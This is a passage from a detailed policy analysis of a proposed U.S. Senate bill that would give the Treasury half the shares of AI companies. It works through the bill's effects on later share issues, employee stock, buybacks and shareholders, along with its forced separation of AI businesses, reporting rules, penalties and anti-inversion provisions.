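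### New shares after the first payment

The bill imposes an "additional tax" whenever a company issues more shares after paying the original tax, so that new shares don't dilute the government's stake. Without it, a company with 100 shares in private hands and 100 in the Treasury's could issue 200 more to private investors, cutting the Treasury's stake from 50 percent to 25. The company calculates the additional tax by the same formula, counting only the new shares, so it must give the Treasury one share for every share it issues to anyone else. The shares it gives the Treasury don't count as a new issue, because otherwise each matching share would require another and the company could never finish paying.

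This second tax changes the economics of raising money. Suppose a company that has already paid the first tax is worth $200 billion. It has 200 million shares worth $1,000 each, and the Treasury owns half of them. The company wants to raise $10 billion, which will make it worth $210 billion.

New investors know that the company will give the Treasury a free share for each share they buy, so they won't pay $1,000. If the company sells x million shares, it will have 200 + 2x million in total, and each will be worth $210 billion divided by that number. The x million shares must bring in $10 billion, so

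x × 210,000 / (200 + 2x) = 10,000

with money in millions of dollars. The solution is about 10.53 million shares at $950 each. The Treasury receives another 10.53 million for free, and its stake grows to about 110.53 million shares worth $105 billion. The older private holders still have 100 million shares, now worth $95 billion.

The table compares this with two alternatives, showing the value of each group's shares in billions of dollars.

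| What the company does | Treasury | Older private holders | New investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | none |
| Sells $10 billion in shares under the bill | 105 | 95 | 10 |
| Sells $10 billion in shares without the additional tax | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Borrows $10 billion | 100 | 100 | none |

Half of the new money increases the value of the Treasury's stake, at the expense of the earlier private shareholders. The tax is therefore not "one-time" for a company that keeps raising money. Axios used that phrase but also correctly reported that companies would give up half of any later increase in their shares.

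Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted a one-time tax because an annual tax, even at a low rate, would eventually give the public control. Avi-Yonah warns that yearly levies in stock could "completely dilute the private shareholders". At 5 percent a year, private owners would hold less than half of a company after 14 years. The bill's additional tax differs because it applies only when a company issues new stock, and it takes only half of each issue.

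The additional tax does more than protect the value of the public's stake. Without it, the Treasury's percentage in the example would fall from 50 to 47.6, but its shares would still be worth $100 billion, because the company would have $10 billion more in the bank. The Treasury would lose only some of its voting power. Private investors who want to keep their percentage often negotiate a right to buy part of each new issue, but they have to pay for the shares. If the Treasury did the same, it would buy 10 million shares at $1,000 alongside the new investors. The company would raise $20 billion, the Treasury would keep its 50 percent, and nobody's existing shares would lose value. But the fund would need $10 billion in cash, and it would start with only shares.

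### The pull toward debt

Because of the additional tax, an investment can add value to the company and still lose money for its existing private owners. Suppose the company in the example spends the $10 billion on a data center that turns out to be worth $15 billion. The company is now worth $215 billion. The Treasury's half is worth $107.5 billion and the new investors' shares are worth $10 billion, which leaves $97.5 billion for the older private holders, $2.5 billion less than they had before. In general, they gain from a share sale only if each dollar raised produces more than two dollars in value.

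Borrowing avoids this problem because the company issues no shares. If it borrows $10 billion for the same data center, its shares are worth $205 billion after subtracting its debt, and the Treasury and the private holders each gain $2.5 billion. Spending cash from earlier profits has the same effect. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow, save their profits, or pay cash for acquisitions. They could also issue debt that converts into shares, but they would owe the additional tax when it converted.

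In this example, the Treasury's stake would be worth $107.5 billion after a share sale but $102.5 billion after a loan. A commission that cared only about the fund's value would therefore vote for share sales, while private shareholders would usually prefer loans.

Young AI developers are the least able to switch to debt, because lenders want steady income and these companies have been spending much more than they earn. R Street cites leaked financial reports in which OpenAI's operating losses in 2025 were 160 percent, presumably of revenue. Such a company has to keep raising money from investors, and under the bill it would give the Treasury free shares each time. A profitable chip maker could pay for its growth out of earnings and might never owe the additional tax on a fundraising round. The tax would therefore put more pressure on new developers than on established suppliers, which fits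 badly with the bill's aim of fair competition.

Another reason R Street expects too much debt is that lenders may assume the government would rescue a company it half owns, so they would lend cheaply and watch the company less closely. The bill bars using the fund's money for rescues, but Congress could pay for one with other money. R Street points out that the government repeatedly helped federally backed mortgage companies, even though their debt stated that the government did not guarantee it. The risk is plausible, but companies would have good reasons to borrow more even if no lender expected a bailout.

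Companies sometimes issue new shares without raising money. In a two-for-one stock split, each shareholder receives one additional share for each one they hold, so nobody's percentage changes. If the Treasury held 100 of a company's 200 shares, it would receive half of the 200 new ones as a shareholder, so the sensible reading is that the company would owe it nothing further. The same reasoning works when two companies that have both paid the tax merge by exchanging shares. It works less well when a private investor converts preferred shares into common ones. The company has to issue the Treasury as many new common shares as it issues the investor, even though the Treasury still holds the preferred shares it received to match the investor's original ones.

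### Stock for employees

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in stock, and the bill explicitly taxes that stock. A common form is the restricted stock unit, a promise to deliver a share if the employee stays for a certain time. The tax would apply when the employee receives the share, even if the company promised it years before the law. The rule covers shares that the company "transferred or delivered", so a company couldn't avoid the tax by giving employees shares it had bought back.

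Suppose a company with 100 million shares has promised its employees another 10 million. Without the bill, the employees would own 10 of 110 million shares, or 9.1 percent. Under the bill, the company would first issue 100 million shares to the Treasury and later issue 10 million each to the employees and the Treasury. The employees would then own 10 of 220 million shares, or 4.5 percent, which is half the stake they expected. The existing shareholders' stake would also be halved.

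Employees with stock options could lose much more. An option gives them the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $1,200 and the share trades at $2,000, an employee gains $800 by exercising the option. The first tax payment doubles the number of shares, so the share price falls to about $1,000. A shareholder loses half, but the employee's option is worth nothing unless the share price rises above $1,200 again. Companies normally adjust options after a stock split, and they could lower the purchase price here too, but the bill doesn't require it. Whether employees could insist on an adjustment would depend on each company's stock plan.

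The tax would also change how companies pay people, because a dollar of stock pay would cost private owners twice as much as a dollar of cash pay. If the $200 billion company gives its employees $1 billion in stock, it has to give the Treasury an equal amount. The Treasury's stake stays at $100 billion, so the existing private shareholders bear the whole $1 billion. If the company pays the employees $1 billion in cash instead, its value falls by $1 billion, and the Treasury bears half of the loss.

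Companies with plenty of cash would probably switch to salaries and bonuses. They could also promise cash payments that rise with the share price, since the bill's definition of equity in a corporation covers only stock. Employees would still benefit if the company did well, and the company would owe no additional tax. A start-up with little cash wouldn't have this choice and would have to compete for engineers against companies that did.

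### Buybacks

In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, usually to return cash to shareholders. It then cancels the shares or keeps them out of circulation, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. The bill has no rule that reduces the Treasury's holding when this happens. If private investors and the Treasury each hold 100 shares and the company buys back 20 from the private investors, the Treasury holds 100 of the remaining 180, or 55.6 percent.

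Buying back private shares at a fair price doesn't make the Treasury richer. In the $200 billion example, the company spends $20 billion on 20 million shares and is then worth $180 billion. The Treasury's 100 million shares are still worth $100 billion, but they now carry a majority of the votes. Buying back even one private share would be enough to give the Treasury that majority. Private shareholders who wanted to avoid this could ask the company to buy an equal number of shares from the Treasury, if the commission agreed to sell. They could also take their cash as dividends, but the fund would receive half, so a company that wanted to pay its private holders $20 billion would have to pay out $40 billion.

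Regular buybacks combined with stock pay would raise the Treasury's percentage year after year. Many large technology companies buy back shares to offset the ones they give employees. Suppose a company starts with 100 private shares and 100 Treasury shares, and each year buys back 2 private shares and issues 2 to employees. The number of private shares stays at 100, but the company must also give the Treasury 2 matching shares each year, so after ten years the Treasury has 120 of 220 shares, or 54.5 percent. The government's stake could therefore grow without any new decision by Congress, which makes 50 percent closer to a minimum than the permanently fixed share that American Action Forum described. Reason also wrote that the government's half would stay at half.

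The bill's one sentence on buybacks deals with how much tax a company owes. A buyback "shall not reduce the number" of shares used to calculate the payment, presumably to stop companies from buying back shares just before the tax so that they have fewer to match. If a company buys back 20 of its 100 shares the week before the tax, it still has to match 100, and the Treasury ends up with 100 of 180 shares, again 55.6 percent.

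That result contradicts the main rule, which requires the payment to leave the Treasury with 50 percent. The sentence also has no starting date, and some companies that would owe the tax have been buying back shares for decades. On a literal reading, a company that once had 100 shares and now has 60 would have to issue 100 to the Treasury, giving it 62.5 percent. The Treasury would almost certainly set a cutoff by regulation, perhaps the date when Sanders introduced the bill. The rule also doesn't cover dividends, so a company could still pay out much of its cash to shareholders before the Treasury became one of them.

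### Who would bear the cost

The first payment would move half of a company's value from its existing shareholders to the public. A founder's 10 percent stake in a $200 billion company would fall in value from $20 billion to $10 billion. Part of the loss would come before the company issued any new shares, because investors would pay less for the stock as soon as they expected the bill to pass. People who bought at the lower price might lose nothing.

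Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shareholders are the right group to charge because they have "the greatest ability to pay". That is correct as a general description of stock owners, since the wealthiest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of household-held stock, according to Federal Reserve figures. Founders and early investors would lose the largest amounts by far.

But many people who aren't rich also own these companies through pension funds and 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Axios asked whether diluting those holdings would take money from the people the bill is supposed to help. The eight large technology companies that the Congressional Research Service singled out make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500 index. By a rough calculation, if half of their value came from businesses that owed the tax, a saver with $100,000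 in an S&P 500 index fund would have about $20,000 in those businesses and would lose about $10,000. The payment that Sanders's office estimates, a little over $1,000 a person each year, would take almost ten years to make up for that. A family of four with the same savings would need about two and a half years, and a person with no stock would gain from the first payment.

Public pension funds would lose half of their holdings in the taxed companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite these funds, which have $5.3 trillion in assets, 14.9 million working members and 12 million retirees, as a precedent for public ownership of private companies. Most of the funds promise retirees a fixed pension, so the loss would fall first on the state and local governments that have to cover any shortfall, and then on their taxpayers.

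After the first payment, the public would share in the companies' losses as well as their gains. Sanders's office said that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If a $200 billion company fell to $120 billion, the fund's half would fall from $100 billion to $60 billion, and the fund would have less to pay out.

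The stake would also come on top of the corporate income tax, now 21 percent of profits. Avi-Yonah compares the idea with an older proposal by the economist Dean Baker to replace that tax with a 21 percent government stake. Under Sanders's bill, the government would collect $21 in tax on $100 of taxable profit and own half of the remaining $79, for a total claim of $60.50. When a company loses money, it can deduct the loss from later profits, so the income tax system bears some of the cost of a failed investment. But the Treasury would contribute nothing toward the new shares it received under the bill.

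Economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the stock transfer could drive AI companies abroad or put those that stayed at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that any prediction about investment is speculative, but they think AI is lucrative enough to withstand a new tax. They also cite the argument that existing tax rules already subsidize AI, so taxing it more would bring its treatment closer to that of other industries.

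Their reply is more convincing for the first transfer than for the additional tax. Once a company owes the first transfer, its owners lose half whether or not they invest more, so the loss gives them no reason to cancel a data center that is already worth building. The additional tax applies to each new dollar the company raises from investors, and the company can avoid it by raising less. Bearer-Friend and Polcz hoped for a rate that would "minimally crowd out private investment", but Sanders applied the 50 percent rate to new investment too.

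## What happens to companies that do more than AI?

Many companies that would owe the tax earn most of their money from something other than AI. Amazon sells groceries and Microsoft sells video games. Sanders didn't want the government to own half of those businesses, so section 4 of the bill would make these companies split their AI business from the rest. The sponsor's summary says this would give the public a stake "in only the AI business".

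Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must require every applicable AI company to complete the split, which the bill calls structural separation, within 90 days. The 90 days start when the bill becomes law for companies that already qualify, and when a company meets the definition for those that qualify later. The rule for later companies refers to those "established" after enactment, so read literally, it misses a firm founded in 2015 that first passes $200 million in AI receipts in 2029. Sanders presumably meant to cover any company that qualifies later.

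The government would take shares only in the AI part of a company. If AI made up 30 percent of a company's value, the government would get half of that, or 15 percent of the original company's value. Axios correctly reported the limit to AI, but the same article also said the government would get half of "everything from Amazon to Nvidia to Microsoft".

### The five conditions

The U.S. Senate text defines separation through five conditions, which all apply to the AI company and not to the business it leaves behind.

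The AI company may not conduct any business outside the bill's four AI fields. This would affect companies that few people think of as AI companies. Suppose a pump manufacturer has $10 billion in sales, including $250 million from cooling pumps for AI data centers. It would have to move that business into a new company, although it accounts for only 2.5 percent of sales.

The AI company also may not own shares in, lend to or otherwise finance any business "other than the applicable AI trade or business". The bill has no exception for ordinary commerce. A company that gives a hospital 60 days to pay its bill is extending credit, and one that keeps spare cash in corporate bonds is lending to the issuers. The FTC would presumably allow both, but it would have to say so. The ban applies only to the AI company, so a non-AI business could still lend to it.

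Another condition prohibits an AI company from having an owner engaged in any other business. This could matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic, because large technology companies own parts of both.

The AI company may not share an officer or director with "any entity" that isn't an applicable AI company. That includes universities and charities, so a director who also sat on a hospital's board would have to leave one of the boards. Partners in venture capital firms, who often sit on the boards of companies they invest in, would face the same choice if they are officers of their firms. The ban covers only officers and directors, so an engineer could work for both companies. Reason describes it more broadly, as a ban on sharing personnel.

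Finally, the AI company may not take part in a joint venture with anyone who isn't an applicable AI company. Leddy leaves this condition out. OpenAI announced its Stargate data-center venture in 2025 with partners that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. If MGX doesn't count as an applicable AI company, OpenAI couldn't stay in a joint venture with it.

The rules on directors and joint ventures favor large AI companies over small ones. An AI start-up with $50 million in sales is below the threshold, so it isn't an "applicable AI company", and a large developer couldn't form a joint venture with it. The bill would let the developer form one with a rival its own size, though antitrust law might block it.

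These conditions are stricter than the sponsor's stated reason requires. If Microsoft moved its AI business into a subsidiary and gave the Treasury half of the subsidiary's shares, the public would have a stake in only the AI business. But Microsoft would own all of its other business and only half of the subsidiary, so it would have a reason to move profits out of the subsidiary. If it overcharged the subsidiary by $1 billion for office space and software, Microsoft's shareholders would gain $500 million at the fund's expense. Full separation removes Microsoft's power to do this. That is a good argument for a strict ownership rule, but it doesn't justify keeping an AI company's directors off hospital boards.

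### When the tax would fall due

The bill would impose the tax on the day a company completes its split or the day the 90-day deadline expires, whichever comes first. The tax would apply only to the separated AI company.

If a company already qualifies when the bill becomes law, waiting until the deadline to separate would not delay its tax. The deadline and the tax's effective date both fall 90 days after enactment, so a company that finished its split in a month would still owe nothing until day 90.

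The wait does matter for companies that qualify later. Suppose a company passes $200 million in AI receipts on 1 October. If it already meets all five conditions, it owes the tax immediately. If it also runs a hotel chain, it has until 30 December to separate the two businesses, and it owes the tax on that date even if it hasn't finished.

The bill is unclear about what happens to a company that misses the deadline. One sentence says that no tax applies "until such separation is complete", which on its own would let a company avoid the tax by never separating. The next sentence prevents this by making the tax due at the deadline, but it imposes the tax on "the separated entity", which wouldn't exist yet. Demanding half of the whole company instead would conflict with the bill, which applies the tax only to the AI part. The most sensible reading is that the AI company would owe the tax from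 the deadline onward and would hand over its shares, with any penalties, once it existed.

### Splitting Microsoft

Microsoft would certainly have to separate. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone brought it $10 billion in revenue in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of its total. That quarter's revenue from OpenAI is 50 times the bill's annual threshold. The table shows where Microsoft's main businesses would probably go.

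| Microsoft business | Likely side | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI models and selling access to OpenAI's | AI | Little |
| Azure, which rents out computing power | Mostly AI | Many customers don't use it for AI |
| Office, with the Copilot AI assistant | Unclear | Microsoft sells the assistant inside the product |
| Bing search | Unclear | AI writes some of the answers |
| Xbox and LinkedIn | Non-AI | Both use some AI |

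Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, is hard to classify because the bill defines an AI data center by the building's equipment. If a site has enough electrical power and liquid cooling, everything in it counts, including unrelated data such as a dentist's appointment records. An older Azure site without that equipment might not count. Since the AI company may not conduct any other business, Microsoft might have to divide Azure building by building, even though customers often keep copies of the same data in several places.

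The result would greatly affect the public's stake. Microsoft's filings suggest that around 70 percent of its AI revenue depends on OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. If that share was the same in September, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $14 billion for the quarter, or 16 percent of its total revenue. Azure as a whole makes up a larger share. It brought in more than $75 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, over a quarter of Microsoft's $282 billion in revenue.

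Under the broad "related to" test, Microsoft could treat all of Office as an AI business and keep it with its models, but the government would then own half of Office. Shareholders would rather leave Office in the non-AI company, which they would own in full. But if that company kept selling Copilot and earned more than $200 million from it, it could qualify as an AI company itself and have to split again. The simplest way to avoid this would be for the AI company to sell Copilot directly to customers as an add-on. The non-AI company would have to keep its AI receipts below $200 million for as long as the law was in force.

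Critics' main practical objection is that a large technology company's AI business is hard to separate from the rest. Axios compared the task to separating online from offline business in 1998, and R Street wrote that AI is "baked into" almost all of these companies' services. They are right about Office and search, but Microsoft could separate Xbox without much argument. Regulators can also draw a workable line through an integrated business, even if it is partly arbitrary. But the problem gets worse with time. A retailer that did no online business in 1998 may do billions of dollars of it now, so a law that split companies along that line would have affected more of them every year.

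R Street also objects that separation would cut off the profits that technology companies use to pay for AI. Microsoft, for example, can currently use money from Office to build a data center. After a split, the Office company could lend money to the AI company or pay in advance for its services, but it couldn't buy shares in it if the FTC applied the ownership condition strictly. Loans might work well for a data center with a long-term tenant, but they are much less suitable for research that may never earn anything, so R Street's objection is strongest for developing new models.

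### Companies that own part of OpenAI or Anthropic

The ownership condition requires that an AI company not be "held by" an entity engaged in any other business. The bill doesn't define "held" or set a minimum percentage, so the term could mean owning any shares at all or owning enough to control the company.

Anthropic's ownership shows why this matters. In November, the company disclosed that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of its stock and Google 13.7 percent after its initial public offering, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock.

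On the strict reading, Amazon and Google would both have to sell their Anthropic shares, because one is a retailer and the other sells advertising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that these shares would generally carry no votes, but the condition has no exception for non-voting shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz described Anthropic's planned offering as a trillion-dollar one. At that value, the two stakes would be worth $284 billion before the tax and $142 billion after it, which is more than five times what the suppliers agreed to buy. The FTC would also have to require Anthropic to separate, but Anthropic can't make Amazon sell its shares.

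Even then, Amazon could keep the part of its investment that it holds as notes, a form of loan that it can convert into Anthropic shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 percent. Until it converts them, it is only a lender, which the bill allows.

The strict reading would also bar mutual funds and insurance companies from owning shares in AI companies, because investing and insurance aren't AI businesses. The bill would give the government half of each AI company for the public's benefit, so Sanders can't have intended to make the funds that hold many people's retirement savings sell their shares in the other half.

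If "held" means controlled, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could keep their shares. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, though that figure dates from OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 and later share sales may have reduced it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 26 percent of the company and appoints its board, would be a harder case, because the FTC would have to decide whether a charity's work is a "business". Several people sit on both boards and would have to choose one, because the foundation probably isn't an applicable AI company.

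The control reading fits the bill's purpose better. The strict reading is still plausible because the financing condition uses similar words, "hold equity in", and clearly covers stakes of any size. Congress could settle the question by adding a percentage.

Amazon and Google might also be able to transfer their Anthropic shares to their own separated AI companies, because the bill appears to let one AI company own shares in another. The tax would already have halved those stakes, to 7.35 and 6.85 percent. The government would own half of each new company, so it would have an indirect claim on 7.1 percent of Anthropic in addition to the 50 percent it held directly. AI companies could then keep owning parts of their competitors after most other investors had to leave.

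### Who would own the new company?

The bill doesn't say who would receive the separated company's shares before the government took its half. The usual method is a spin-off, in which a company gives its shareholders shares in the new company in proportion to what they already own. This would conflict with the strict reading of the ownership condition, because many of the shares would go to mutual funds. A company could also sell its AI business for cash, but buyers would pay only about half of what it would be worth without the tax.

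A spin-off is normally tax-free if it meets the requirements of section 355 of the tax code. But the original company owes tax on the new company's gain in value if anyone acquires half or more of the new company as part of the same plan. The Treasury would acquire half, and the bill doesn't suspend this rule, so a company could owe billions of dollars in income tax on a split that the bill requires.

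The bill also doesn't say how a company must divide its cash, debts and patents. Suppose a company has an AI business worth $400 billion and other businesses worth $600 billion. If the split is even-handed, its shareholders have $800 billion after the tax and the fund has $200 billion. If the company first moves $100 billion of debt from its other businesses to the AI business, the AI company's shares are worth $300 billion and the rest is worth $700 billion. After the tax, the shareholders have $850 billion and the fund has $150 billion. A long contract letting the other businesses use the AI company's models cheaply would have a similar effect. The fund couldn't object as a shareholder, because it wouldn't own any shares until the split was over.

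The FTC would have little guidance for enforcing the separation. Section 4 takes up about a page and a half, most of it definitions. It gives companies no way to submit a plan for approval, to dispute what counts as AI or to ask for more time. It sets no penalty for failing to separate. When Congress gives the FTC a new law to enforce, it often makes a violation an unfair or deceptive practice, so that the agency can use its existing procedures and fines. Section 4 doesn't do this. The FTC might still be able to go to court, but a company could dispute the agency's power to do so for months.

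### Is 90 days enough?

Past break-ups took much longer. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, the country's dominant oil company, and gave the company six months to comply. Standard Oil distributed shares in 33 subsidiaries to its shareholders that December. This was about as easy as a large break-up can be, since the subsidiaries were already separate companies with their own refineries and pipelines.

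The break-up of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, is a closer comparison because the company had to divide equipment and staff that its local and long-distance services shared. AT&T agreed to the split in January 1982. A court approved the terms that August, in a decree that gave the company six months just to submit a plan, and the split took effect on 1 January 1984. The process took almost two years, about eight times as long as the bill allows, even though AT&T had consented.

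The bill's deadline would be more realistic if the FTC accepted a legal split first and a practical one later. The bill requires a company to adopt an "operating structure" and doesn't ban contracts between the two halves. After ordinary spin-offs, one company often runs the other's payroll and computer systems for a year or two. Microsoft might create a new legal entity within 90 days and take longer to separate the operations. Even so, it would need audited accounts for a business that had never kept its own, and it couldn't finish dividing its assets until the Treasury had decided what counts as AI.

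In the past, Congress has allowed more time when ordering a whole industry to separate its businesses. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gave companies that owned banks two years to give up most of their other businesses, and the Federal Reserve could extend the deadline a year at a time for up to three more years.

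## How would the tax be collected and avoidance prevented?

An AI company would file a tax return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and send the Treasury its new shares. Finding every company that owes the tax would be harder for the IRS than counting the shares, since company accounts often don't show how much revenue comes from AI. The bill therefore requires large buyers to report what they spend on AI and who sold it to them, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested.

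### Reports from large buyers

A proposed section 6050BB of the tax code would require businesses to report their purchases of AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics if they buy more than a set amount in a tax year. The buyer would give the IRS each seller's name and address and the amount of the purchases, and send each seller a statement of the total. Consumers wouldn't have to report anything.

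The sponsor's summary gives the reporting threshold as $25 million. The U.S. Senate text instead uses the amount in section 448(c)(1), which determines whether a business is small enough to use simpler accounting methods. That amount is $25 million before adjustment for inflation, and IRS guidance puts it at $32 million for tax years that begin in 2026.

The threshold applies to a buyer's total spending, so the reports would miss some large sellers and include many small ones. A company with 2,500 business customers that each spend $100,000 has $250 million in AI sales, enough to owe the tax, but none of those customers would have to report unless it also spent heavily with other sellers. A buyer that spends $33 million on servers from 11 suppliers would have to report all 11, even if each sells only $3 million a year. Corporate groups could also avoid reporting by spreading purchases among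 subsidiaries, because the bill combines related companies only when it measures a seller's receipts.

Buyers would often have to guess whether a purchase counts, because an AI service is covered only if the model's training passed the bill's computing threshold, and many developers keep secret how much computing they used. The rule also applies to businesses that "purchase" AI data centers, which doesn't obviously include tenants, so a landlord could collect billions of dollars in rent that nobody reports.

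The reports would help most with equipment makers. A chip company may not know whether its products end up in AI data centers, but a customer that installs them does, and would have to tell both the IRS and the chip company. This works only when the customer buys directly from the chip company. The reports also matter less than they would for an income tax, where every unreported dollar reduces the tax owed. Under this bill, a company that reports $4 billion in AI receipts instead of $5 billion would still owe half its shares.

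The bill adds these reports to the tax code's list of information returns. Under current law, a business that forgets to file one usually pays a few hundred dollars, but if it deliberately ignores the rule, it can owe 10 percent of the unreported amount, or $4 million on $40 million of purchases.

### Failing to file

Under the bill's text, an AI company that didn't file its own return would owe an extra $1 million. A company that filed on time but sent no shares wouldn't owe this penalty, though Leddy describes it as a penalty for failing to remit the tax.

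The bill's flat $1 million penalty is tiny for a tax of this size. The ordinary penalty for filing late is 5 percent of the unpaid tax per month, up to 25 percent, but the bill exempts companies that don't file from it. If a company owed shares worth $100 billion, the ordinary penalty could reach $25 billion, or 25,000 times the bill's flat amount.

The new penalty is harsher than the ordinary one in that it makes no exception for a company with a reasonable cause for not filing. A pump manufacturer that didn't file because it honestly believed its sales had nothing to do with AI would owe $1 million if it was wrong. It could owe that amount repeatedly, because the penalty applies to "any return" and the company would owe additional tax whenever it issued new shares. Businesses file most federal excise tax returns quarterly, so a year of missed returns might cost $4 million.

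### Underpaying

If a company underpays, the bill recalculates the tax at a rate of 60 percent instead of 50. A company with N shares would then owe 1.5N new shares instead of N. The penalty is 1.5N minus the number of shares the company has already sent. If it sent 0.8N, the penalty is 0.7N.

It isn't clear whether this penalty includes the 0.2N that the company still owes in ordinary tax. If it does, the company sends 1.5N shares in total, and the government owns 1.5N of 2.5N, or 60 percent. But the bill requires the penalty to be "added to the tax". If that means added to the full tax of N, the company owes 1.7N in total, and the government owns 1.7N of 2.7N, or about 63 percent. The table compares the two readings for other underpayments.

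| Shares the company first sends | Government's final stake if the penalty includes the unpaid tax | Government's final stake if the penalty comes on top of the full tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99N | 60% | 60.2% |
| 0.8N | 60% | 63.0% |
| 0.5N | 60% | 66.7% |
| None | 60% | 71.4% |

Sanders probably intended the 60 percent reading. Subtracting the shares already sent from 1.5N gives exactly the number needed to reach 60 percent, while the 63 percent reading counts the unpaid shares twice. But a fixed 60 percent stake would be a strange penalty, because a company that is one share short would end up in the same position as one that sends nothing. A single missing share would cut the private owners' stake in a $200 billion company from $100 billion to $80 billion. The 63 percent reading at least penalizes large underpayments more than small ones.

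The penalty could still be too weak to deter a company that expects to escape notice. Suppose the owners of a $1 billion company send no shares. They keep $1 billion if the IRS never finds out and $400 million if it does, compared with $500 million if they pay properly. On average, they keep more by evading the tax unless the chance of being caught is above 83 percent. A famous AI developer would certainly be caught, but a mid-sized maker of cooling equipment might not be. Criminal law would provide much of the deterrence, since willful tax evasion carries up to five years in prison.

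Section 6664 of the tax code creates a further gap. It limits this category of penalty to cases where the taxpayer has filed a return, and the bill doesn't change that. A company that filed a return and sent 99 percent of the shares it owed could lose 60 percent of its ownership, while one that filed nothing might owe only the normal 50 percent and $1 million. A court might avoid this result by giving more weight to the bill's words "any underpayment", but Congress could fix it with one sentence. Section 6664 also excuses taxpayers who had a reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which would protect many companies that misjudged whether their business was "related to" AI.

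Whoever owned the company's shares when it paid the penalty would bear the cost. If the IRS won a dispute five years after the original return, investors who had bought in the meantime would be diluted along with the founders, and the managers responsible might have sold their shares and left.

### Moving abroad

American tax law generally treats a company as American if it is incorporated in the United States, wherever its staff work. A company can therefore try to become foreign by merging into one incorporated abroad, in a deal called an inversion. Its shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the foreign company, and the business often carries on as before.

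Current law already treats the foreign company as American if the old shareholders end up with at least 80 percent of it. According to The Tax Adviser, a company in which they hold at least 60 but less than 80 percent counts as foreign but faces restrictions for ten years, such as a ban on using past losses to reduce tax on certain gains. These rules don't apply below 60 percent.

The bill would lower the ownership threshold for AI companies. A foreign company that acquired substantially all of an American AI company's property would count as American if the American company's former owners held more than 50 percent of the foreign company's shares, by votes or value. Democrats in Congress proposed a similar rule for all companies in 2014. The table shows the effect on an American AI company worth $400 billion that merges with foreign companies of different sizes, assuming each company's shareholders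 receive a share of the combined company in proportion to their company's value.

| Value of the foreign company | Old American owners' share | Current law | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 89% | American | American |
| $150 billion | 73% | Foreign, with restrictions | American |
| $300 billion | 57% | Foreign | American |
| $500 billion | 44% | Foreign | Depends on where it operates |

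In the last case, the merged company would still count as American if its managers ran it mainly from the United States and it had at least 25 percent of its employees, pay, assets or income there. Only one of those four measures would have to reach 25 percent. An AI company that merged with a larger foreign partner would therefore still owe the tax if the merged company kept its executives and a quarter of its payroll in San Francisco.

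The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. It defines substantial business as the Treasury did on 18 January 2017, when a 2015 regulation was in force. Under that regulation, a corporate group needs at least 25 percent of its employees (by both headcount and pay), assets and income in the country, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The Treasury could raise these percentages but not lower them. The sponsor's summary leaves out both this exception and the 25 percent condition in the management test.

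An AI company could use the exception to avoid the tax by moving its legal home to Ireland with 30 percent of its staff, pay, assets and income, and leaving the rest in California. It would qualify even if its shareholders stayed the same and its executives never moved. A company with $40 billion in data centers would need to have about $12 billion of them in Ireland. This is expensive, but the data centers would still be useful, and avoiding the tax on a $200 billion company would save its owners $100 billion. The Treasury could respond by raising the threshold to 50 percent.

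Companies would have the best chance to leave before they owed the tax. Merging into a foreign company normally requires approval from holders of a majority of the shares, so the government could block a merger once it held half the votes. The stricter 50 percent rule applies only to companies that already count as applicable AI companies. For example, a start-up worth $1.5 billion with $150 million in AI receipts could merge into a foreign company worth $500 million. Its old owners would hold 75 percent of the merged company, which is below the general 80 percent line, so the merged company would count as foreign. It could then grow past $200 million in AI receipts.

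The bill also has no cutoff date to catch companies that leave while Congress is debating it. The 2014 proposal had one, and it would have covered mergers completed before the proposal became law.

### Companies founded abroad

The relocation rules apply only when a foreign company acquires an American one. They don't cover a company that was foreign from the start, such as the French AI developer Mistral or a new business that an American founder incorporates in the Cayman Islands and staffs entirely in California.

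The tax applies to "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI receipts, and the bill doesn't require the company to be American or to have American customers. Read literally, the bill would require Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to give the U.S. government half of its shares.

The relocation rules support both a worldwide and a domestic reading of the tax. They suggest a domestic one because, if the tax already applied to foreign companies, moving abroad wouldn't avoid it and Sanders would have had little reason to include the rules. But they also refer to "a domestic corporation which is an applicable AI company", and "domestic" would be unnecessary if every applicable AI company were American. Leddy treats the bill as a tax on domestic AI activities. Courts would probably agree, because they presume that American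 laws don't apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

The worldwide reading would also be very hard to enforce. Congress can override the charter of a company incorporated in Delaware, but Taiwanese law governs how TSMC issues shares. If TSMC refused to issue them, the IRS could try to seize its American property, but that would risk a serious dispute with Taiwan.

Even if the bill is read to tax only American corporations, foreign companies' American subsidiaries would owe the tax if they met the receipts test. TSMC makes AI chips in Arizona through an American corporation, so the government could take half of that corporation without taking a stake in the parent. But the bill also requires an AI company to separate from owners in other businesses, and the FTC would have to decide whether TSMC's work for phone makers meant it had to sell its Arizona plant.

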